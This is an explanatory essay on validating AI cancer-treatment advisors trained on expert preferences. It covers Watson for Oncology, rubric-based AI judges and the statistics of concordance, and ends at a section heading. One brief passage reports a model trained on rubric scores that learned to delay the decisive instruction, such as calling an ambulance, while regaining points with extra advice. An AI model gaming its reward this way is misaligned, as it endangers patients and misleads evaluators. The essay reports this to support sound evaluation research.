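# Validating AI advisors trained on one institution's expert preferences

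## How a cancer treatment advisor came to learn one hospital's preferences

Watson for Oncology was a computer program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began developing it in 2012 with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a specialist cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals on five continents. Its makers trained it on what a small group of experts would recommend, not on what happened to patients who followed such recommendations. Other advisory systems learn the same way, including some language-model advisors of 2025 and 2026, and validating them raises the same questions that Watson for Oncology raised first.

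In 2017 Jean Thompson, a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into the program and clicking a button labeled "Ask Watson". For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the hospital's oncologists had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice. How much more confident he should have been depends on whose judgment the regimen represented. The recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so Jupiter's oncologists had in effect received a second opinion from one hospital in New York. Jupiter's medical director of thoracic oncology wrongly told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the program mistakenly believed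 it drew on how clinicians around the world treated colon cancer, and on what had worked best.

Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, uncovered this in an investigation that Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The reprint's closing note dates the original to September 5, 2016, which is a year too early. The text discusses a conference held in 2017, and *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM’s Watson supercomputer*, the reporters' own account of their work, gives the date as September 2017.

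### Tumor boards and decision support

Cancer treatment often combines surgery, radiation and drugs, and few doctors are expert in all of them. Many hospitals therefore hold a tumor board, also called a multidisciplinary team, where cancer specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment plan. Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, was an early customer for Watson for Oncology. Its board of 12 to 15 oncologists met weekly, according to ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations* (2016). S.P. Somashekhar, who chaired the cancer center there, told STAT that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for.

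Clinical decision support is software that takes in a patient's details and returns information or treatment options, which a clinician can accept or reject. One long-established kind applies written guidelines directly. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* describes a French example for breast cancer, OncoDoc2, in which clinicians answer questions along a decision tree to reach the recommendation a regional guideline gives for that kind of patient. A user who doubts the advice can retrace the branches and find the rule. Users of Watson for Oncology could not trace its advice to a rule in this way, because it had learned from worked examples.

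What a system learns from examples depends on its training target, which is what its developers teach it to reproduce. Here the target was the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors chose. This kind of target is an expert label, an answer based on someone's judgment, and the hospital whose experts supply the labels is the source institution.

A reference standard, or ground truth, is the set of answers an evaluator scores the system against, and different people can supply it. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) tested the program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Its reference standard was the consensus of a panel of the hospital's own oncologists, who counted a treatment as acceptable if it complied with the hospital's practices. An outcome is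 what happened to the patient, such as survival, relapse, side effects or quality of life. A program could reproduce New York's choices perfectly and score badly in Bangkok, but neither result would show which hospital's patients lived longer.

### Building the advisor

The first prototype covered lung cancer. IBM, Memorial Sloan Kettering and the health insurer WellPoint described it in *Beyond Jeopardy!*, a 2013 conference abstract. The engineers configured the program to read medical language and extract attributes, the facts about a patient that bear on treatment. Suwanvecho and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, explain that the later breast cancer module had 270 attributes, covering family history, other illnesses, genetic profile, the tumor's characteristics, earlier treatments and the state of the major organs. Experts had verified each one as relevant to treatment decisions.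 Choosing the attributes already involved judgment, since a fact left off the list could not change the advice. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, told STAT that the training cases took no account of the economic and social problems of patients in poorer countries.

The 2013 team then trained the program on 420 manufactured cases, which describe invented patients, and 525 anonymized cases. Each case paired a patient's attributes with the treatments that the doctors thought right. The program was meant to follow consensus guidelines where they gave a clear answer, and Memorial Sloan Kettering's own best practice where the guidelines were too coarse to fit a particular patient. In 11% of cases, for example, the doctors wanted to deal with a dangerous metastasis (a tumor that has spread from the original site) before starting the treatment in the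 guideline. This may well be good medicine, but it is also how one hospital's way of doing things entered the system, and the abstract still reported every plan as adherent to guidelines.

Accounts of the later training cases conflict. The STAT reporters wrote in 2017 that after their first sessions on a cancer, the doctors used real cases from the hospital to reinforce the lessons by repetition. Advisory Board (2018), a health care research firm, reported IBM's position that the recommendations rested on data from real patients. Internal IBM documents that STAT obtained in the summer of 2018 described synthetic cases instead, as did IBM's chief medical officer for oncology, Nathan Levitan, in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* in 2019. Levitan presented the synthetic cases as a strength because historical records might bias the program toward the patients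 who happened to come to Memorial Sloan Kettering, and would lag behind changes in practice. His point about the patients was reasonable, but the same hospital's doctors wrote the synthetic cases, so the method did not correct any bias in their choices. The disagreement does not affect the training target, because even where the trainers used real cases, according to STAT, they did not teach the program to base its advice on whether those patients had lived or died.

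It is doubtful how much of this was learning. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review from July 2026, classes Watson for Oncology as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning. People had entered much of its content by hand and had to keep updating it. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, a study of lung cancer, mentions updates every one to two months. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told STAT that keeping the system current was a struggle. A single conference presentation had recently changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and the trainers could respond only by adding new literature and cases.

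When a hospital submitted a patient's details, the program sorted treatments into three groups: "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in orange (yellow, in the Bangkok team's description) and "not recommended" in red. It returned nothing for some patients outside its scope, such as those with an isolated metastatic lung tumor.

Sources differ on what green means. The Chinese lung cancer study defines a recommended treatment as one that strong evidence supports. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, an IBM-funded 2022 review by Emani, Rui and colleagues, defines it as one that adheres to Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. For many patients, the same drug meets both definitions. When it doesn't, a doctor who has the first definition in mind will mistake the New York hospital's preference for a research finding.

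The program's literature search made that misreading easy. By December 2015 the system had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals, and it was adding about 10,000 articles a month, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician*. It searched these texts for articles that matched the patient and the treatment, and displayed them beside its advice. The advice itself came from the training doctors had given the system, and the articles were added to support it.

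Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, noticed that the program recommended taxanes for some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes, a type of chemotherapy drug, only when the cancer had reached the nodes, and the supporting study showed that they worked in those patients. The program's trainers may have had a good reason for the recommendation, but the study didn't explain it and Kang could not find out what it was.

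### Coloring the options for bladder cancer

Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a training session on Manhattan's Upper East Side, where the hospital and IBM were preparing the bladder cancer module. Three oncologists, one each for surgery, radiation and drugs, sat across a table from five IBM engineers. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, led the doctors.

Several minutes in, they reached patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said the operation seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, was not associated with longer survival. Another was more chemotherapy, this time with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this the hard part of the work because not every decision had a randomized trial behind it, and without evidence "you don't know if something should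 be in green".

The format still required the doctors to answer each of the many scenarios. They had a large body of evidence for some, but others had no clear answer or depended on what the patient would want, which the doctors couldn't know. A patient might reasonably accept a lower chance of survival to keep a working bladder, or refuse to.

The doctors were doing what oncologists do every week with real patients, and none of this reflects badly on them. The problem is that their doubts were lost when their judgments were reduced to three colors. A tumor board that is unsure can say so and record its doubts in the patient's notes, but a green rating doesn't show whether several trials favor the treatment or three people in New York leaned toward it one morning.

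IBM and its trainers gave incompatible answers when asked about this influence. Deborah DiSanzo, the general manager of IBM's Watson Health division, denied that the hospital's role created any bias: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said that DiSanzo had meant Watson in general. Her statement was wrong about Watson for Oncology, because the millions of articles did not determine its recommendations. More training cases would not have helped either. Additional labels from the same doctors smooth out their mistakes and inconsistencies, but they also make the program reproduce the doctors' shared preferences more faithfully.

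Seidman acknowledged the bias and defended it, calling it "very unapologetic". He said the hospital followed the evidence where it existed, and that where it did not, long experience with thousands of patients was "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". He thought doctors who seldom saw a rare cancer should have the benefit of that experience. Whether expert choice deserves this standing is a separate dispute, but Seidman's account is more useful to an evaluator because it indicates that the cases to examine are those with thin evidence.

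Some foreign specialists were unpersuaded. Martijn van Oijen, an epidemiologist at the Academic Medical Center in the Netherlands, said that Memorial Sloan Kettering had many top specialists but no monopoly on expertise. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that houses oncology at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, complained that the system relied too heavily on American studies. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it also supplied the program with international journals such as the Lancet and the European Journal of Cancer. This reply addressed only the literature given to the system, which did not determine the treatment it recommended.

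### Sale and disappearance

IBM wanted to turn oncology expertise into a commodity, according to MIT Technology Review. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes consulting fees as well. The Cancer Letter's *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology* (2016) reported the first Chinese deal, made through a local partner, Hangzhou CognitiveCare. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreed to use the program, only two of them in the United States. After the STAT investigation, IBM put up a web page of favorable comments from hospitals, patients and physicians (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*). Sales continued, and in July 2018, according to Advisory Board, IBM said that 230 hospitals used the program and that it covered 13 types of cancer.

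These hospitals used the program differently. At Bumrungrad, the oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and staff could add local treatments to the system. Nan Chen, who managed the program there, said the doctors saw little point in this because they didn't need software to repeat what they had just taught it. Chen's company was also the majority owner of UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, which had no oncology specialists. Doctors there followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen presented this as the system's great success, and it may have been one if the alternative was treatment by generalists with little or no cancer training. However, nobody on the staff was equipped to notice a bad recommendation.

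The program's decline is harder to date than its rise. Korea Biomedical Review described it as "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals about two years after one of them, Konyang University Hospital, adopted it in April 2017. In 2019 Levitan still spoke of hundreds of hospitals and health systems, though that figure included IBM's related oncology products. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell health care data and analytics assets from Watson Health to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. The firm's announcement (Francisco Partners, 2022) listed the main products in the deal but did not name Watson for Oncology, so it is unclear exactly when IBM stopped supplying it.

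The method remained in use after IBM's product was discontinued. *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) presents OncoBrain, a platform that drafts cancer treatment plans using a large language model. It retrieves specialist literature, has a separate safety layer, and draws on what its developers call "expert-derived long-term memory". The developers tested it on case summaries that a GPT model had drafted and clinicians had edited, and specialist oncologists judged the resulting plans. The technology has little in common with IBM's, but as with IBM's product, experts supplied part of the system's knowledge, the cases were partly invented, and the reference standard was expert opinion. The test did not measure patient outcomes.

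An evaluator of any such advisor must detect three things. The first is inherited local practice, meaning recommendations that reflect the source institution's habits, resources or values rather than evidence that holds elsewhere. The second is contested ground truth, where qualified experts with the same information give different but defensible answers, as they might have done for the bladder patients. The third is automation bias, where users follow advice that their own judgment or the available evidence should have led them to reject.

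## Expert choice as a stand-in for the best treatment

Developers train AI advisors on the treatments a hospital's doctors chose because those choices are on record, whereas nobody can observe which treatment would be best for a patient. The doctors' choice, or expert label, is therefore a proxy for the best treatment. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call the assumed link between a proxy and what it stands for a measurement model, and argue that every predictive system has one even if its developers never wrote it down. For Watson for Oncology, the assumption was that the best treatment is the one Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors would pick. Testing such a program on new cases cannot check this assumption if the same doctors supply the answers.

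Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one assumes that a system predicts its proxy perfectly and considers what concerns remain. Even if Watson for Oncology had predicted the New York doctors' treatment choices perfectly, a doctor in Bangkok would not have known whether those choices were right, or whether they suited a patient in Thailand.

### What goes into a recorded choice

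A hypothetical 72-year-old woman has had a small breast cancer removed. She will take hormone-blocking tablets and must decide whether to add several weeks of radiation. In this example, good trials have established that for women like her, radiation makes the cancer less likely to return in the same breast but does not lengthen life. She asks for an opinion at two excellent hospitals, whose specialists have read the same trials and agree about them. Specialists at the first hospital record "tablets and radiation", and those at the second record "tablets alone".

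Both hospitals had the same evidence, so their disagreement had other causes. The oncologist at the second hospital watched the patient struggle onto the examination table and judged her frailer than her notes suggested. The wishes she expressed also depended on what she was asked, since she said she dreaded a second cancer when asked about that but could not face daily travel when asked about treatment trips. The first hospital has a radiation machine down the corridor, while the second sends patients to a center two hours away. The doctors also hold different values. Those at the first hospital regard any avoidable recurrence as a failure, and those at the second want a strong reason before giving an older patient a treatment that will not help her live longer. Chance also played a part, because the second hospital's tumor board was divided and the member most in favor of radiation was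 on vacation.

Neither hospital made a mistake, but only some of what influenced their choices belongs in advice to a third hospital. The evidence belongs there, and frailty and wishes should enter as facts about each new patient. The distance to a radiation machine is a good reason only where that distance applies. The doctors' values may be defensible, but a user should know whose they are. The vacation should have no influence. A developer can't separate these influences using a training set that contains only the patient's listed attributes and the final choice. A system trained at the first hospital would learn that women like this one receive radiation, and would recommend it even to a woman who lives two hours from the nearest machine.

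Simplifying a label can also permanently destroy information. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used mushroom dataset, built from a field guide, with only two classes, edible and poisonous. Its creator prudently put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class but kept no record of which ones they were. For decades, models trained on the dataset have learned to classify those mushrooms as poisonous. In much the same way, Watson for Oncology's three colors did not record the doubts of the doctors who assigned them.

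### Why developers use expert labels

Andrew Seidman makes the best argument for expert labels, which is that long experience is the best guide available where no trial exists. Expert labels are also quick to obtain. A specialist can revise one the day after a conference, whereas measuring ten-year survival requires following patients for ten years.

Experts also know things that records omit. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching its managers evaluate five AI tools for reading scans. Developers had reported high accuracy for all five, but all five disappointed when the hospital tried them. The researchers explain this by distinguishing "know-what", the explicit answer an expert gives, from "know-how", the practiced skill that produces an answer worth trusting. A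 radiologist's know-how includes comparing a scan with earlier ones, weighing the patient's history and phoning a colleague. The labels contained only the know-what. For one breast cancer tool, the labeling experts had not looked at earlier images, because the developers wanted people and machine to work from the same information, though Lebovitz and colleagues say that skipping those images in ordinary practice would be malpractice.

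This helps the case for some expert labels more than others. When a doctor treats a real patient, unrecorded knowledge shapes the choice, and a little of it reaches the label. Doctors who label written cases, as Watson for Oncology's trainers did with synthetic ones, can 
only use what is on the page. However, choices made in real care also reflect the hospital's equipment, budget and waiting lists, so labels that contain more of the doctors' know-how will usually also contain more of these local influences.

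### The argument for outcomes

Medicine had this dispute in the 1990s, when the evidence-based medicine movement set out to replace the opinions of individual experts with data from many patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI has gone back to relying on expert opinion. They tabulated the training data of 20 medical models. Sixteen were language models, and none of these had trained on real treatment outcomes, defined as records of a treatment together with what then happened to the same patient, though several had trained on patients' notes or scans. The other four had trained on outcomes, but they process coded events from health records rather than language. Trainee doctors, unlike the language models, spend years seeing what happens to the patients they treat.

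Tests of these models have the same gap. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published evaluations of language models that were nominally about treatment. Of these, 702 (89%) used a guideline or human opinion as the reference standard, and 51 used real outcomes. A language model first sorted the evaluations by title and abstract. The researchers checked the results, but individual entries may still be wrong. The imbalance is far too large for such errors to explain.

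Their first example of the harm concerns RxQA, a set of multiple-choice medication questions. Its developers had Google's Gemini model check each answer against the drug's official label, which the US regulator approves, before pharmacists reviewed the questions. Kaul and Khurshid ran a real case through the automated checks. A 28-year-old woman had been admitted to hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis, and carried one altered copy of a gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Because the label does not cover this use, Gemini accepted the answer that the drug would be ineffective and rejected the one the researchers consider correct, "effective, with low certainty". Two newer Gemini models made the same error.

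Kaul and Khurshid then attached the published report of the case, and Gemini chose the right answer. It still rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so the report had not simply biased it toward the drug. Its earlier mistake came from the drug label it had been told to trust. This is a good argument against treating a drug label as complete, but a weaker one for training on outcomes. One patient's recovery cannot show what would have happened without the drug, and Gemini corrected its answer after being given another published text.

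The second example is a prescribing cascade, in which doctors mistake a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe another drug for it. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure was taking diltiazem, which made her legs swell. The furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium. Her physician replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her other tablets, because she often missed doses. Her heart condition and swelling improved. OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, recommended more furosemide and additional drugs, and described its plan as "guideline-directed".

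Two ChatGPT products for medical users also missed the cascade, though one came closer than Kaul and Khurshid's summary suggests. It advised stopping diltiazem, though for a different reason (the drug is risky in a weakened heart), and warned against raising the furosemide dose aggressively. The case exposes a limitation of guidelines, which rarely tell a doctor to work backward through old prescriptions. But correctness is again judged by one doctor's plan and one patient's recovery.

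### What outcome data leave out

Doctors can use a biopsy to determine whether a lump is cancer, but they can't test later whether a different treatment would have served the patient better, because she received only one. Statisticians call the result of the untried treatment a counterfactual. Without it, outcome data are harder to learn from than they seem.

The main danger is confounding by indication, which occurs when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome. For example, a group of 200 women like the invented patient might include 100 who are fit and 100 who are frail. Their doctors give radiation to 80 of the fit women and 20 of the frail ones. Radiation has no effect on survival, so after ten years 80% of the fit women and 40% of the frail ones are alive whether or not they received it. Among the 100 who had radiation, 64 fit and 8 frail women survive, or 72%. Among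 the 100 who did not, 16 fit and 32 frail women survive, or 48%. A system trained on these outcomes would overestimate radiation's effect on survival by 24 percentage points. Confounding can also make a useful drug appear to increase deaths if doctors reserve it for their sickest patients.

If the records show who was frail, an analyst can remove the false benefit by comparing fit women with fit women and frail women with frail women. If the doctor noticed the frailty but nobody recorded it, the usual statistical corrections cannot fully remove the error, as Guerdan and colleagues explain. Expert labels are attractive because they reflect this unrecorded knowledge, which also makes outcome records misleading.

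Expert experience has the same problem. A doctor who remembers patients doing well on a treatment remembers only the patients who were selected for it. Kaul and Khurshid make this criticism of clinical opinion, and it weakens Seidman's appeal to long experience with thousands of patients. If a hospital has always given its fittest patients the same operation, its surgeons may overrate that operation in good faith. Their labels will then include the mistake without the data that might have exposed it.

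Delay is a more ordinary obstacle. One radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that it takes at least a year to learn whether a scan read as clear was clear. The developers of two breast-imaging tools had such evidence from biopsies or follow-up, but the hospital's trial compared the tools mostly with a single radiologist's reading. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was wrong. The wait is longer in cancer treatment, where doctors may have stopped using a drug by the time its ten-year results arrive.

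Someone must also decide which outcome counts. Radiation offers the invented patient nothing if the target is survival, but she should have it if the target is freedom from recurrence. If the target is quality of life, the answer may depend on the drive to treatment. Outcomes are therefore proxies too. Guerdan and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a model predicted the cost of patients' care as a substitute for their medical need, which produced racial disparities in access to help. Training on outcomes moves the value judgment from the doctor who labels each case to the developer who chooses the measure. The judgment may then be easier to see, but it affects every patient at once.

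Kaul and Khurshid anticipate much of this. They would train models on long-term patient records but test them against completed randomized trials, since random assignment removes confounding by indication. They accept that trials can be small, exclude typical patients and report only average effects, and that most record databases are not ready for large-scale training. They want a gradual shift over some years. With these qualifications the proposal is sound, but it helps least with the decisions that most need an expert, where no trial exists and doctors had reasons they did not record.

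### Three targets compared

Written guidelines are a standard partway between one hospital's choices and patient outcomes. A committee of experts writes them after reviewing the evidence, so they depend less on any single hospital. But they must be simple enough for people to follow, and they can take years to write. Oncology sometimes moves faster, as with the lung cancer guideline that changed within a week of a conference. Kaul and Khurshid note that in the United States, following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. An advisor that always follows guidelines may therefore give advice that is easy to defend but wrong for the patient.

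The table applies the Oracle Test to each target.

| | One hospital's choices | Written guidelines | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a flawless system would predict | What that hospital's doctors would do | What the committee recommends | What happened to patients after the treatment they received |
| What the user still would not know | Whether the doctors were right, and whether their reasons apply elsewhere | Whether the advice suits an unusual patient or newer evidence | What another treatment would have done |
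| Whose values it contains | The labeling doctors' | The committee's | Those of whoever chose the outcome |
| Time needed for an update | Hours or days | Often years, occasionally a week | Months to decades |
| Where it is most useful | Rare or unstudied cases | Common cases with settled evidence | Treatments with trials, or with good records of why doctors chose them |

Guerdan and colleagues describe a method that combines expert decisions with observed outcomes. It uses the experts' decision as the label where they consistently agree, and the observed outcome elsewhere. The method assumes that experts who consistently agree are right, which is a fair assumption if they trained in different places but a poor one if they work in the same hospital, where they may agree out of shared habit.

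### Rubrics and AI judges

Few developers in 2026 would ask doctors to color treatment options green. A language model writes paragraphs, and there is no single correct paragraph to compare them with. Developers instead use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should or should not contain, each worth a number of points. A second language model, the AI judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, the score for one conversation is

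score = points for the criteria met ÷ total of all positive points,

where harmful content carries negative points. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) puts the number of physicians involved at 262, from 60 countries. This is a much broader group than Watson for Oncology's couple of dozen trainers, and no one hospital's habits are likely to dominate it. The target is still expert judgment.

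The invented patient shows how a doctor's preference can affect an answer's score. A doctor at the first hospital might give 8 points for recommending radiation, 5 for continuing the tablets and 2 for explaining side effects. An answer that recommends tablets alone and explains their side effects would earn 7 of 15 points, or 47%. A doctor at the second hospital might instead give the 8 points for recommending against radiation, and the same answer would earn 100%.

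Such preferences do appear in real rubrics. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, replacing foreign drugs, emergency numbers and blood pressure categories. Among the criteria whose wording changed, 17.7% received a different verdict under the adapted rubrics than under a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same material again. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights by hand, with no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. Its own rubrics come from guidelines, so it replaces one target in the table with another.

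OpenAI also tested whether its judge, GPT-4.1, could replace physicians, and concluded that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid examined what that agreement shows about accuracy. GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether 5,105 answers were factually accurate, and all three gave the same verdict on 3,380 of them (66.2%). If these shared verdicts are correct and GPT-4.1 is wrong about all the rest, its accuracy is 66.2%. The clinicians are then right on the 3,380, on another 467 where both disagreed with GPT-4.1, and half the time on the 1,258 where they disagreed with each other, for an accuracy of 87.7% (Kaul and Khurshid print 87.6%). If GPT-4.1 is instead right every time, the clinicians' accuracy falls to 78.5%, although the agreement figures are the same.

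Both scenarios are unlikely, and more extreme ones are possible, because all three could have been wrong together. But the arithmetic is correct, so agreement between a judge and clinicians cannot show which of them is more accurate. That would require evidence from outside the group, which the dataset does not contain.

Kaul and Khurshid also asked what experts draw on when they write criteria. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built on clinicians' own conversations, has 1,135 criteria, 985 of them clinical. The researchers traced 881 of the 985 (89%) to a passage in a guideline or similar document, then lowered the figure to 86% to allow for errors by the language model that did the matching. In large studies of actual care, doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts at a desk defer to documents and leave out what they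 know from practice. The gap is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the first percentage is the share of written criteria that a document supports, while the second falls whenever a busy doctor forgets a test or a patient refuses one. If they are right, rubrics lose much of the practical knowledge that was the best reason for asking experts.

A rubric used only for testing leaves the model unchanged. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. *MedUPS* (2026) describes a system for uncommon medical cases in which the judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on four criteria. The most heavily weighted is whether the answer matches the clinical action, finding or diagnosis in the rest of the case record. The reward is

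R = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) ÷ 14.

When the record continues with a treatment decision, the model scores highest by reproducing what a clinician did, so its training target is a new form of Watson for Oncology's. The developers fixed the weights in advance and did not test how much those weights matter.

Physicians do not have to write the rubric themselves. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses language models to turn existing reference answers into lists of 7 to 20 criteria, so any preference in a reference answer can pass into the rubric and then into the trained model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces case-by-case rubrics with reusable ones and reports results competitive with those from human-written rewards at a much lower cost. Both methods lower the cost of applying expert preferences, but they also make it harder for an evaluator to trace a preference to the expert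 it came from.

AI judges add their own errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies "vacuous credit", in which a judge awards a high score even though the required information is missing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other faults. In an evaluation of advice on children's care, when AI judges were asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, a model trained on summed rubric points learned that it could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and recover the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when scored on physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

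Abou Mrad and colleagues want blinded assessors who had no part in building the judge to compare each changed system with the version it would replace. They also looked at studies of clinical models trained on judges' scores, and found none that had prospectively compared training on judges' labels with training on clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge.

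## What agreement with clinicians can and cannot show

IBM's main public evidence for Watson for Oncology was how often it agreed with clinicians. In December 2016, IBM announced that the program had matched the tumor board at Manipal Hospitals in 90% of breast cancer cases. In another post, IBM reported agreement of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer at the same hospital, and 83% overall at Bumrungrad in Bangkok.

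Evaluators call such a rate concordance:

concordance = cases in which the advisor's recommendation matches the clinicians' choice ÷ cases compared.

Concordance with clinicians makes up so much of the evidence on treatment advisors largely because a hospital can calculate it within weeks from records it already has. But the result depends heavily on what evaluators count as a match and which cases they compare.

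### One set of patients, four rates

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of the program. Seven of them gave full counts, covering 1,738 patients. The program rated the doctors' chosen treatment "recommended" in 959 cases, "for consideration" in 503 and "not recommended" in 166. It did not cover the other 110 cases. These counts give four different agreement rates, depending on whether "for consideration" counts as agreement and whether the uncovered cases are included.

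| | All 1,738 cases | Without the 110 unsupported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only "recommended" counts as a match | 55.2% | 58.9% |
| "For consideration" also counts | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Most Watson studies used the second row. One reason to do so is that many cancers have more than one reasonable treatment, and the program offered the orange ones as suitable alternatives. In *Journal Review*, a critique of the Manipal study, Enrico Coiera (2018) objects that matching the doctors' choice to any treatment on a list, rather than to a single recommendation, gets easier as the list gets longer. An advisor that rated every treatment "for consideration" would score 100%. Coiera suggests reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice appeared, as evaluators of search engines do.

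Leaving out unsupported cases is fair if users can tell in advance which patients the program covers. The agreement rate then applies only to those patients, but press releases that quote it tend to omit this restriction.

Some matches also occur by chance. Suppose a hospital gives chemotherapy to 90% of patients with a certain cancer, and an advisor recommends it for 90% too. If each picked its patients without regard to the other, both would choose chemotherapy in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both would omit it in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree 82% of the time even if the advisor knew nothing about individual patients. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes this chance agreement:

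κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa (κ) equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the hospital and the advisor agree in 90% of cases and chance agreement is 82%, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%. If both instead spread their patients evenly over ten treatments, chance agreement would be only 10%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.89. The formula takes a single choice from each side, so applying it to Watson for Oncology would require first reducing the program's graded list to its top option.

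### Agreement and accuracy

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't show whether the treatment was any good. When an advisor and a board agree, both may have chosen the best treatment available, in which case the advice reassures the doctors without changing anything. Both may also have chosen a worse one, in which case the match gives the doctors false confidence and leads the developers to think the program works. When they disagree, the advisor may have found a better treatment than the doctors did, which is the reason a hospital would buy it, or it may have recommended a worse one. Concordance counts every match as a success and every mismatch as a failure, so an advisor scores higher when it repeats the doctors' mistakes than when it corrects them.

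Kaul and Khurshid describe a prescribing cascade in which OpenEvidence advised giving more furosemide. An evaluator who used the original furosemide prescription as the reference standard might have scored this advice as a match, but it did not match the plan of the physician who later worked out the cause.

It is possible to calculate how far an advisor's accuracy can depart from a board's. Suppose that a board chooses rightly for 85 of 100 patients, and that an advisor picks the same treatment as the board for 90 of them. For those 90 patients, the two are right or wrong together. Let x be the number of the ten disputed patients for whom the board was right, and y the number for whom the advisor was right. The board's remaining 85 − x correct choices all fall among the agreed cases, so the advisor made them too. Therefore

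advisor's correct choices = 85 − x + y.

Both x and y are between 0 and 10. If the advisor was right about all ten disputed patients and the board about none, the advisor was right about 85 − 0 + 10 = 95 patients in total. If the board was right about all ten and the advisor about none, the advisor's total is 85 − 10 + 0 = 75. The advisor's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The same bounds hold if some patients have two right answers. In general, an advisor's accuracy can differ from the board's by no more than the rate of disagreement.

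As agreement rises, the range of possible accuracy narrows around the board's own accuracy. An advisor that always matched the board would be right for the same 85 patients and repeat all 15 mistakes. An advisor that is right for 95 must disagree with the board at least ten times. A developer who tunes a system for maximum agreement therefore also removes its chance of improving on the board.

Agreement is less informative in practice than in the example, because nobody knows that the board is right 85% of the time. If the board were right only half the time, an advisor that agreed with it in 90% of cases could be right anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time. Reviewing the ten disputed cases would show whether the advisor or the board did better on them, but not how many mistakes the two share. In the example, they share 5 mistakes if the advisor was right in all ten disputed cases and 15 if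 the board was.

### The Manipal study

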